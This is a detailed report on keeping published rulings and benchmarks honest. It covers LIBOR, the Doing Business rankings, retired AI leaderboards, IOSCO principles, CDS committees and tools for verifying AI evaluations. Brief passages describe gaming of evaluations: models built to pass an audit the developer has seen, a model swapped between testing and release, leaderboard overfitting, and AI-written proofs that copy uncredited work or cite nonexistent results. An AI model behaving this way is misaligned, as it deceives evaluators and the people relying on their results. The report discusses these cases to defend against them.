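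Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted rates to adjust them to help the traders' bets, and some arranged this with other banks. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks also submitted rates that were too low because a high rate would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay American and British authorities about $450 million, and penalties across the industry eventually reached billions.

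LIBOR lasted another decade after the scandal. Regulators first tried to repair it by bringing in a new operator and legal supervision. The deeper problem was that banks had largely stopped making the kind of loan it was meant to measure. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of Britain's financial regulator, said that for one version of LIBOR the panel banks had made only about 15 relevant loans in 2016. The banks disliked having to guess, especially after the fines. Bailey said the regulator would not compel them to keep submitting estimates after 2021, and the main dollar rates ran until 30 June 2023.

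### One loan before and after the switch

The Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) replaced dollar LIBOR. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, which are so numerous that a few false reports would hardly move the rate. But SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR, because a lender with good collateral takes less risk. Switching contracts to SOFR without an adjustment would have moved money from lenders to borrowers, so the industry added a fixed spread equal to the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month LIBOR, the spread was 0.26161 percentage points.

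New contracts could use SOFR, and many old ones could be renegotiated. The hard cases were contracts that nobody could easily change, such as bonds that needed every holder's consent. Their fallback clauses often required someone to ask several banks for a rate and, if the banks didn't answer, to keep using the last published LIBOR. This works for a day's interruption, but after a permanent closure it would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022) warned.

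Congress passed the LIBOR Act in March 2022 to keep these contracts working. The act cancelled fallback clauses that relied on LIBOR itself or on a poll of banks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal LIBOR Transition Legislation* (2022). Contracts with a workable alternative kept it. If a contract had no usable rate left, and nobody with the power to choose one did so, a SOFR-based rate selected by the Federal Reserve automatically replaced LIBOR after 30 June 2023. The act also added the spread adjustment and protected people from being sued for using the new rate.

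Take a $1 million loan at three-month LIBOR plus 2 points, with rates close to those of mid-2023. Interest for a 91-day quarter, on the usual 360-day year, would be:

| | Base rate | Spread adjustment | Lender's margin | Total | Interest for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with LIBOR | 5.55% | None | 2% | 7.55% | $19,085 |
| After, under the act | 5.27% | 0.26% | 2% | 7.53% | $19,038 |
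| SOFR with no adjustment | 5.27% | None | 2% | 7.27% | $18,377 |

The act changed the payment by $47, while switching without the adjustment would have cost the lender about $700 a quarter. The old fallback clause, which froze LIBOR, would have done more harm over time. If SOFR later fell to 4.3 per cent, the borrower would pay $16,586 a quarter under the act but $19,085 under the old clause.

This retroactively changed private contracts on an enormous scale, and it didn't leave everyone in the same position as before. LIBOR tended to rise relative to safer rates when banks were in trouble, and a fixed adjustment no longer compensates lenders for that. But the parties had little room to influence the result, because the formula was public and the adjustment had been fixed in March 2021, more than two years before the switch.

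### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank ended its Doing Business report much more abruptly. The report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. The governments competing for higher rankings were also the bank's shareholders and customers.

Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business* under pressure from the office of the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. The bank was seeking more capital from its members at the time and needed China's support. China ranked 78th, but the bank's review concluded that it should have been 85th. Georgieva disputed the findings about her role. For the 2020 edition, a senior official, Simeon Djankov, overruled the team and told it not to recognise three Azerbaijani reforms,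 according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. Azerbaijan ranked 34th, but the bank's corrected figures put it 28th.

Staff had reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the World Bank paused the next edition of *Doing Business*. It cancelled the report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank 2021). Eight days earlier, its internal evaluators had sent management a draft study of how countries used the rankings, and they then had to turn their recommendations into lessons for other indicators, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

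The bank kept the old reports online with its corrections and reviews, so researchers can check whether a score used in an earlier paper was disputed. It had no replacement ready, so the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency that uses such scores to choose which countries receive aid and had relied partly on Doing Business data, had to find other measures. The bank published its new report, B-READY, in October 2024, covering 50 economies without an overall ranking.

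### Two AI records that closed in 2025

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, tested open AI models on a common set of benchmarks. It stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, when its second version listed 4,576 models. Its operators said the tests had become obsolete because they didn't measure newer models' reasoning or ability to act as agents, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

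The leaderboard's records remained useful after it closed because Hugging Face had published detailed results as well as final scores. Kearns later used the raw results to see how models did on each subtask of a reasoning test for which the leaderboard had shown only a combined score. He found complete results for 4,395 models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also used the leaderboard, as evidence that influential tests generally gave no credit for answering "I don't know". Hugging Face had run the tests with public software, so anyone with enough computing power can still test a new model in the same way. Nobody could do that for Arena, because its scores depend on people continuing to vote.

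Model makers lost more than researchers did. burtenshaw announced the retirement the next day, listed other leaderboards, starting with Arena, and said that sharing the load was more sustainable than relying on a single company. One user replied that the alternatives mainly showed large providers' models, whereas the old leaderboard had let small developers enter and compare their own work with the official figures.

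An archive also has to be easy to find. When Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's first version in 2024, a user who relied on it for work complained in Hugging Face's *Archive of the last leaderboard* that the results had vanished. A reply explained that their location was given in the blog and documentation.

Papers with Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to software and kept tables of the best results on each benchmark, closed in July 2025. When it joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, it had promised to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) argues that the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old result tables and links that outsiders had contributed.

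The loss is probably smaller than that suggests, because the site had released its data under a licence that let others copy it. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds about 300,000 links between papers and code, along with many of the result tables. But the site's address now leads to Hugging Face's list of popular papers, so a reader who follows a link from an older paper to check a claimed record doesn't reach the table that supported it. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's own leaderboards are also narrower, because they only include models that are publicly available on its platform.

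In June 2026 Niels (2026), an engineer at Hugging Face, announced a revival of the site at a new address. AI agents read papers and build the tables, and he checks the results. One employee is now responsible for rulings that a large community used to share. In the same discussion, a person who said they had managed the original site at Meta wrote that the company had let it "rot".

### What an orderly closure needs

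| Operator or measure | Notice before closure | Replacement | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrade | None | None | Account balances, with cash missing |
| Future Fund prize | None | A smaller contest with different rules | The entries, which authors had published |
| National Arbitration Forum | Days | Whatever a court allowed | Agreements, in some courts |
| LIBOR | Almost six years | SOFR, imposed by law where necessary | Nearly all contracts |
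| Doing Business | None, after a pause of over a year | A different report three years later | Reports and corrections |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Little or none | Other leaderboards | Detailed results and test software |
| Papers with Code | Little or none | Narrower leaderboards, then a revival | Much of the data, but not the original pages |

A leaderboard operator can easily give notice before closing. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced that it would archive its leaderboards at the end of April 2025, then moved the date to mid-May. It closed the site to new accounts when it gave notice and planned to keep past results on display. If an operator holds money, giving notice can do harm unless the money is already safe. If Intrade had announced its closure a month ahead while it was $700,000 short, the first customers to withdraw would have been paid in full, leaving the last ones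 to bear the whole loss.

A replacement measure matters most when a contract has years left to run, and the parties need to choose it before either side knows who will benefit. LIBOR had a plausible substitute because many other interest rates move in similar ways. Arena's score has no such substitute. Closing a bet on it at the last price before news of the shutdown, much as Intrade did, would at least give both sides something they could calculate in advance, provided someone had kept their money safe.

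## Which institutional rules make a ruling harder to buy or rewrite?

After banks manipulated LIBOR, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market regulators, issued *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). Its 19 recommendations are for anyone who publishes a figure that settles other people's contracts, and they have no legal force unless a national regulator adopts them. IOSCO had interest rates and market indices in mind, but an AI leaderboard that settles bets has many of the same weaknesses.

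### IOSCO's rules for a published measure

IOSCO's rules on conflicts of interest are meant to prevent capture. An operator should disclose any material conflict and make sure nobody who helps produce the figure earns more when it rises or falls. If the conflict comes from the operator's owners or its other business, an independent oversight committee should include people from different groups of users. A small company may lack the staff to separate these roles, so IOSCO lets it explain what it does instead. This keeps costs down, but it leaves the operator to decide whether its own explanation is adequate.

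Published methods make errors and favouritism easier to spot. The operator should explain how it calculates the figure, where it uses judgement, how it corrects mistakes and what the figure can't measure. It should also publish a short explanation with each new figure. But rivals can copy a published method, and contestants can exploit it.

Before a material change, the operator should explain exactly what will change and when, give users time to comment, and publish their comments with its replies. It should define "material" in advance so that it can't call an awkward change minor. Consultation protects people with open contracts, but a known fault stays in place until the consultation ends.

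Staff who had no part in a disputed figure should investigate complaints about it, and the complainant should be able to take the complaint to the operator's governing body. An auditor should check whether the operator follows its own method, and an outside auditor should do this when conflicts of interest are serious. But the operator still appoints the auditor, so the incentive problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat remains.

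To prepare for closure, the operator should write down how it would choose a replacement and whether it could keep the old figure running while contracts expire. It should also encourage users to put fallback clauses in their contracts. Such a plan is inexpensive to write, but a failing operator may not be able to afford to keep the old figure running for years.

### Did operators follow the rules?

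The operators of LIBOR and two similar rates, Euribor and Tibor, improved their governance faster than they proved that their figures were sound. IOSCO (2014) found significant progress on oversight and codes of conduct. But none of the three supplied all the data needed to show that its rate rested on real transactions in an active market, so IOSCO gave no rating on that principle. It rated all three "Not Implemented" on explaining each day's figure.

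IOSCO (2016) found that the operators had carried out most of its recommendations. A wider review in 2015 found that operators had made the most progress on governance, according to Investment Executive. These reviews are good evidence that operators adopted the rules, but they don't measure whether manipulation fell. LIBOR still had to close because banks made too few loans to each other, which better committees couldn't change.

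A later dispute shows that investors cannot assume regulators agree when auditors find a rate compliant. IOSCO's *Statement on Alternatives to USD Libor* (2023) reported that some rates competing to replace LIBOR shared its "inverted pyramid" weakness, with a large volume of contracts resting on a small number of transactions. IOSCO told the operators and their auditors to stop calling these rates "IOSCO-compliant". A week later the operator of one of them, Ameribor, replied that independent risk and accounting firms had found the rate compliant, according to Mayer Brown (2023). Supporters of the rates accused IOSCO of ignoring its own principles and failing to back up its conclusions, according to *CSRs fight for survival after 'damning' Iosco verdict*.

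### The rules applied to Arena

IOSCO's recommendations translate fairly easily to Arena:

| Rule | Arena's position | A change that would bring it closer |
|---|---|---|
| Control conflicts | It sells evaluations to companies it ranks | Name the ranked companies that pay, and have an independent committee review changes to the scoring |
| Publish methods | It publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, but not how many votes remove a "preliminary" label | State the number, and explain each large correction to a score |
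| Consult before changes | In May 2026 it announced that it would add votes going back to March | Publish the expected effect on each model before the change, then invite comments |
| Handle complaints | Its own staff read emails and messages on GitHub | Have someone uninvolved investigate by a deadline |
| Accept an audit | Outsiders can check the published code and data | Give an outside auditor every vote, including those the filter removed |
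| Plan for closure | Polymarket's contracts treat the loss of the leaderboard in different ways | Promise notice and a permanent archive, and advise contract writers on fallback clauses |

Arena has one advantage over LIBOR, because it counts real votes, while LIBOR relied on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. But IOSCO considers a benchmark most transparent when users can replicate the published figure, and Arena doesn't publish enough data for that. Publishing all the data could expose users' private conversations and give developers more material to train on. An auditor bound by confidentiality could recalculate the scores without either risk.

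A few hundred votes, or one maths problem, can move a model past a threshold on an AI benchmark. That matters little for a small bet, but much more if a regulator or a large investor uses the same threshold.

### Committees that rule on defaults

IOSCO's principles suit figures that an operator calculates by a set method. Other rulings require people to interpret a contract, and the credit default swap market has used committees for this since 2009. A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan. The seller pays the buyer if a named company or government defaults or suffers another listed "credit event". If an auction then values the borrower's debt at 30 cents on the dollar, the seller of $10 million of protection pays $7 million.

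Before 2009, each buyer and seller of a credit default swap had to settle separately, and a seller could delay by denying that a default had occurred. Now a committee's ruling binds everyone with a standard contract. Each of the five regional committees has places for five investors and ten dealers, the firms (mostly large banks) that trade swaps with clients.

A ruling that a credit event has occurred needs 80 per cent of the votes, or 12 out of 15 on a full committee. The ten dealers therefore need at least two investors to vote with them, and any four members can block a ruling. If the vote falls short, three outside reviewers hear both sides and make a binding decision. Each firm has one vote however much it trades, so it can't buy more votes the way UMA token holders can.

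The protection weakens when seats are empty. In 2024 most of the committees had nine dealers and three investors. Ten of the 12 votes were enough for a ruling, so the dealers needed only one investor to join them. Investors also bet on defaults, often in one direction, so they don't reliably balance the dealers.

In *To the market's credit, there is no evidence that the process has* (2012), the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, cites the mixed membership and the 80 per cent rule as defences against members acting like a cartel. The legal scholar Dan Awrey objected that the dealers were ruling on contracts they were parties to, so they might vote for whatever paid them or trade favours across several rulings.

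### Argentina's default

On 31 July 2014, the committee was asked whether Argentina had defaulted. A "yes" would send up to $532 million to buyers of default protection, including the hedge fund Elliott Management, which sat on the committee. According to a Bloomberg article carried by NZ Herald, Elliott's representative asked to sit out the vote. The rules didn't allow it, and a firm that abstained twice in a term would lose its seat. Every member, including Elliott, voted "yes" the next day.

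Elliott's vote therefore didn't decide the result. The investment company Pimco presumably voted "yes" too, although one of its funds had sold protection on an index that included Argentina. Pimco later cast the only vote against including some low-priced yen bonds in the auction. Including them would increase what sellers of protection had to pay, so the vote matched Pimco's financial interest, but Pimco may also have had a legitimate objection to the bonds. The case gives little reason to think the default ruling was wrong, but a system that forces a firm to vote on its own payout invites distrust.

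The unanimous result is also weaker evidence than it looks. An ISDA official often held an informal poll before the formal vote, so members could see how the others were leaning and avoid sending the question to outside reviewers. In 2024 some people told the law firm Linklaters that members were reluctant to cast a minority vote because others might accuse them of voting in their own interests.

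Linklaters reviewed the committees for ISDA in *Report for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, Inc* (2024). The committees had answered 142 questions in five years, about 57 per cent of them within 30 days, and had used outside reviewers only four times since they began. Most of those Linklaters consulted thought the rulings were generally right, but nine of the organisations consulted were committee members.

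Committee members have needed written policies on conflicts of interest since 2016. But the person who casts a firm's vote may still know how much the firm stands to gain, and the committees' secretary doesn't check whether members follow their policies. One regulator pointed out that the banks that manipulated LIBOR also had conflict policies.

### Taking the ruling away from the traders

Linklaters proposed adding three independent members, perhaps retired judges, and said that they could block a ruling by voting together. But on a full committee of 15 they would be one vote short, because the other 12 members would have exactly the 80 per cent needed to pass a ruling.

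ISDA (2024) reported broad support for appointing independent committee members, publishing the reasons for rulings, and having a separate body write the committees' rules. The committees had previously amended their own rules, and Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees records a vote to do so without a public comment period. The law firm Ashurst reported that a proposal to have independent auditors check members' compliance was not approved.

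The new rule-making body, the Governance Committee, began work in July 2025. That October, it voted to seek an administrator on the understanding that market participants would generally stop making the rulings (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2025). In June 2026, ISDA announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would be the administrator and would help move the rulings to people outside the market, but the announcement set no date for that change (ISDA, 2026).

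This would remove a conflict that voting thresholds can only limit. But banks and investment funds still have great influence over the rules, with 13 of the 16 representatives at the October meeting. S&P Global also had a representative there. ISDA said that infrastructure firms, presumably including S&P, would not help write the criteria for choosing the administrator, but the minutes don't record whether S&P would stay out of the final vote.

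An independent panel will also cost more. Members of the CDS committee serve without pay, according to IFR's *Shrinking CDS committee sparks questions over US$9trn market's future*, and fewer firms want to join. A lawyer quoted in IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025) warned that finding retired English judges to sit at short notice was neither easy nor cheap. An AI bounty programme might have to pay for a chemist as well as a judge.

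### Three ways to change a rule

A fair panel can still do harm if someone changes the rule it applies. IOSCO asks operators to announce when a change will take effect but doesn't say whether it should cover old entries. Suppose a leaderboard corrects a bias in its method, which raises a model's score from 1,546 to 1,553. Traders already have bets on whether the model will reach 1,550:

| How the change applies | Winner of the old bet | Benefit | Cost |
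|---|---|---|---|
| To future entries only | "No", at 1,546 | People get the terms they accepted | Old scores keep a known error, and new models' scores aren't comparable with them |
| To everything | "Yes", at 1,553 | Every score uses the better method | Money moves between people who had agreed to the old method |
| Old and new results appear side by side | "No", if the contract keeps the old method | Readers can see that the correction added seven points | The operator must run both methods, and developers can advertise whichever score is higher |

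If an answer key is wrong, Epoch AI should correct every score that depends on it, since nobody benefits from a false picture of what a model can do. But a reward for finished work should follow the terms people accepted, which is why GitHub's promise to honour old prices was fairer than HackerOne's cut. An operator can do both by publishing the original and corrected results and settling old contracts on the terms people accepted.

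Arena already does something similar when it publishes scores with and without style control. It could have done the same for its May 2026 change by calculating each score with and without the newly added votes. Having figures for both LIBOR and SOFR over the same years also made it possible to calculate the adjustment between them. The IOSCO principles suggest keeping an old benchmark for a fixed period where feasible. This may not be feasible if the old questions have leaked or developers have withdrawn the models.

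A developer that changes a threshold in its safety framework could report whether each model already in testing passes the old threshold and the new one. If a model failed the old threshold but passed the new one, outsiders would know that it passed because of the change. The developer might still have a good reason for the change, but would have to defend it to people who could see that result.

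### Why a second opinion may not help

An appeal can correct honest mistakes even if the operator controls the people who hear it. Suppose an operator gets 10 rulings in 100 wrong, six by accident and four to please a paying customer. If the losers appeal all ten and an independent panel corrects 80 per cent of the errors, two wrong rulings remain. If the panel depends on the same customer, and corrects 80 per cent of the accidental errors but lets the four slanted rulings stand, about five wrong rulings remain, four of which favour the customer.

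Someone other than the operator has to appoint the panel, or the operator can choose people who share its views. The panel also needs money that the operator can't withdraw after an unwelcome decision. An operator can punish panelists for independent decisions by withholding work, as Elizabeth Bartholet said the National Arbitration Forum did to her. HackerOne's mediators face a milder version of this problem.

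The outside reviewers for credit default swaps are more independent than that, because they don't belong to the firms on the committee and can step aside if they have a conflict. But the committee appoints them and hears every question first. A trader who loses a unanimous vote can't take the ruling to them, so the review is more a tiebreaker than an appeal. IOSCO's complaints procedure is weaker still, because the investigators can work for the operator.

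A bounty platform could do better by charging every company a fixed yearly fee for appeals and having finders and companies jointly appoint a panel for fixed terms. The finder might pay a small deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds. The platform would have to hold disputed rewards until the panel ruled. A full hearing makes little sense for a $200 bounty. There is little direct evidence of how well this would work for AI, though the incentives behind it are clear.

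### When operators compete

Rival operators have a reason to find each other's mistakes, as Datacurve did with SWE-bench Pro. An established rival also gives people an alternative if an operator closes or changes its rules. The objection is that contestants who can choose which operator judges them will choose a lenient one.

Research on credit ratings and car inspections supports that objection. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

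These findings are correlations, but they fit the incentives, because issuers paid for the ratings and drivers paid for the inspections. Competition can have the opposite effect when the new competitor is paid by those who rely on its ratings. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. S&P probably had more to lose from a generous rating once investors could compare it with one from an agency that didn't need the issuer's business.

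AI developers can't stop anyone from testing a model that is already public, so a harsh leaderboard can keep ranking their models, though it may lose early access or paid work. Developers can also choose which results to advertise. If five equally good models compete on five unrelated leaderboards, each model has a chance of 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67 per cent, of coming first on at least one by luck. A buyer can avoid being misled by choosing the leaderboards before seeing the results, or by asking for the results from all five.

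Random assignment goes further because it keeps competitors in the market but prevents the contestant from choosing among them. In the table, the evidence for each safeguard is strong if it includes a controlled experiment, moderate if several real cases or studies support the safeguard, mixed if the cases or studies conflict, and weak if it is mainly argument or records of adoption. "Yes" means that the safeguard directly addresses the problem, though it may not always solve it.

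| Safeguard | Error | Capture | Rule change | Closure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest controls | No | Partly | No | No | Weak |
| Published methods and data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly, if others can rebuild the measure | Moderate |
| Consultation before changes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Weak |
| Internal complaints procedure | Partly | No | No | No | Weak |
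| Outside audit chosen by the operator | Partly | Little | Partly | Partly, if it checks customers' money | Mixed |
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks | Yes | Yes | No | No | Strong, but from outside AI |
| Balanced committee with an 80 per cent vote | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mixed |
| Separately appointed and funded appeals | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Weak |
| Old terms for old entries | No | Partly | Yes | No | Moderate |
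| Old and new results side by side | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Moderate |
| Competing operators | Yes | Depends on who pays | Partly | Yes | Mixed |
| Closure plan with a named replacement | No | No | Partly | Yes | Moderate |

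## Can technical tools replace trust in the operator?

Committees, audits and appeal panels are only as reliable as the people who run them. Some technical tools let a contestant or relying party check part of a ruling without trusting anyone's honesty. But each tool covers only a small part of the operator's job, so an operator can use one correctly and still run a bad test.

### A fingerprint of the test

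An operator can use a cryptographic commitment to fix its questions, answers and rules in advance without revealing them. It puts them in a file, runs the file through a hash function, which is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string. For example, the widely used SHA-256 function turns "hello world" into a 64-character string beginning b94d27b9, and "Hello World" into one beginning a591a6d4.

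Suppose an operator prepares a maths contest and records in a file that the answer to question 1 is 317 and the pass mark is 60 per cent. The operator adds a long random number to the file and publishes the file's fingerprint before entries open. After the contest it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint. If the operator had quietly raised the pass mark to 65 per cent to fail someone, the fingerprints would not match. The random number prevents guessing. If the file held only an answer between 0 and 999, a contestant could compute all 1,000 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

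*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It must be "hiding", so the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and "binding", so nobody can feasibly produce a different file that matches it. Neither property makes the test fair or correct. If Epoch AI had committed to the first version of FrontierMath, the fingerprint would have matched despite the errors, and it wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had a copy. An operator could also publish fingerprints of several versions and later reveal whichever one suited it, so the rules must specify which one counts.

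*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process in which the developer sees the audit data before it commits to a model, which would let it build a model to pass that particular audit.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used encryption for a similar purpose. They published ten research-level maths questions in February 2026, kept their own answers encrypted while people tried the questions on AI systems, and posted the solutions on 13 February.

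An operator that wants to reuse a test can't reveal it afterwards. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes that the operator give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it used the test it committed to but keeps the contents secret. A developer could use the same method to show that its models were improving on a private test. But *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls such results "information-free in a vacuum", because outsiders can't tell whether the questions are hard or worth asking.

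### Reporting fewer scores

An operator that keeps its answers secret can still leak them through the scores it reports. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, gives contestants the test questions without the answers and scores each set of predictions they submit. It limits how often they can submit and bases the final ranking on answers not used for the public leaderboard. The public leaderboard can still mislead people during the contest.

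Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how a contestant could exploit a leaderboard. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50 per cent, and answers each question the way most of those 500 did. The majority vote adds up their small advantages over chance, so the combined answers should score about 61 per cent on the leaderboard. They should score only 50 per cent on new questions, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject.

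Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports less:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden answers.
2. Compare the result with the contestant's best reported score.
3. If the result is higher by more than a set margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and report it.
4. Otherwise, report the old score again.

With a margin of one point and a best reported score of 70, submissions that score 70.4, 69.2 and 70.9 all get the reply "70", while one that scores 71.3 gets "71". A contestant who starts at 50 can receive at most 50 new scores, however many entries they submit. From every other reply, they learn only that the entry didn't improve the score enough.

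Under the random-answer attack, the error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions make it about ten times as large. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin by testing whether each improvement is larger than chance would easily explain. When they attacked it with random answers on 4,000 labels, its error stayed within the range expected from luck. They also used it to re-run a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The original contest had shown little sign of contestants exploiting the leaderboard, so this second test mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an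 honest contest.

Contestants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version of the Ladder that applies the margin to each place in the ranking instead of each team. The Ladder also can't stop a developer from entering many private variants on Arena and choosing one that voters really prefer. It also relies on the operator to run the algorithm honestly and to have the right answers.

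### Testing inside sealed hardware

Developers don't like to give testers their models, and testers don't like to share their test questions. A trusted execution environment can hold both in a sealed part of a computer, with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests a model inside a sealed computer. The computer starts a program whose code is public, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the program that is running. The developer and the auditor each check that statement. The developer then sends its model and the auditor sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them. The program runs the test and releases only an overall result. The hardware then signs a record that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the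 questions, and the program publishes the record in a public log.

A user can later check whether the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one in the log. This check would expose a substitution like Meta's with Llama 4 Maverick. Sealed testing might also help METR, which had to rely on Anthropic's own records of how its unreleased models performed.

The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an unsealed processor and $0.12 on a GPU, so sealed testing cost about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU testing. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the unsealed processor with the GPU. The researchers also had to compress the model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and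 it scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on a GPU.

Newer GPUs can run in a sealed mode themselves, which has removed most of the slowdown. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent in processing speed on NVIDIA's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a larger loss, 11.5 to 20.2 per cent, when the chip handled many requests at once. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the lowest figure deserves some caution. Even a 40 per cent loss would be acceptable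 for a test that runs once before a model's release.

The developer and the auditor still have to trust the company that makes the hardware, because its secret key signs the records. Researchers have also found several ways to break into sealed environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which signature to believe. But every extra machine holds a copy of the model and the questions, and one faulty machine can leak them.

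Sealed hardware can't show whether the test questions are good, and it makes errors in the answer key harder to notice, as FrontierMath's secrecy does.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can take over deciding whether an answer is correct. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, and a program called Comparator, designed to resist cheating, checks every step. The set has no answer key, so it can't have the kind of error that spoiled the original FrontierMath.

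Somebody still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero upwards), so a formula copied from a paper can mean something its author didn't intend. An AI system could then prove the wrong statement, and the software would accept the proof because it is valid for that statement. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. It said that its staff were not Lean experts and that there might be errors, and it was looking for outside reviewers. Epoch published all the statements, so anyone who knows Lean can check them.

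The same question arose on a larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42 per cent of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results this is easy to check. One proof shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, is never zero in a large region where it might have been. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a mistake.

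Requiring Lean can also make an AI system look weaker than it is. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A system might solve a problem and run out of money before it finished translating the proof into Lean.

Epoch AI also sets that budget. It gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI (2026) reported at the end of October that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems between them. One advantage of a fixed budget, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, is that every model faces the same problems on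 the same terms, so the failures count as well as the successes.

### Two days of grading at Harvard

Mathematicians can also grade proofs written in ordinary language, so the AI system doesn't have to translate them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026 to grade 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. The organisers ran the four competing AI systems themselves and gave each solution a random animal name, so that the referees didn't know which system had written it. Two or three referees judged whether each solution was essentially flawless, needed minor revisions, needed major revisions or should be rejected. The editors then gave each solution a single verdict.

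The main difficulty was distinguishing minor from major revisions, which decided whether a solution passed. The organisers told referees to ask themselves whether they would trust a specialist to fix the mistake without checking the fix. Referees could reasonably differ on that, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's result as "six or seven" out of ten. Lean would have accepted or rejected each proof outright.

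But the referees found problems that Lean can't detect. Some solutions to a geometry problem followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz so closely that they reused its labels, without giving him credit. In another case, two solutions cited papers for results those papers didn't contain, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the claims.

The process still depended on trust in the organisers, who chose the problems and made the final decisions. Their project had accepted donations from OpenAI, whose model was competing, and from Anthropic. They used company money for costs such as the referees' research grants, but not to pay the editors. They also published the referees' reports so that outsiders could examine the reasoning.

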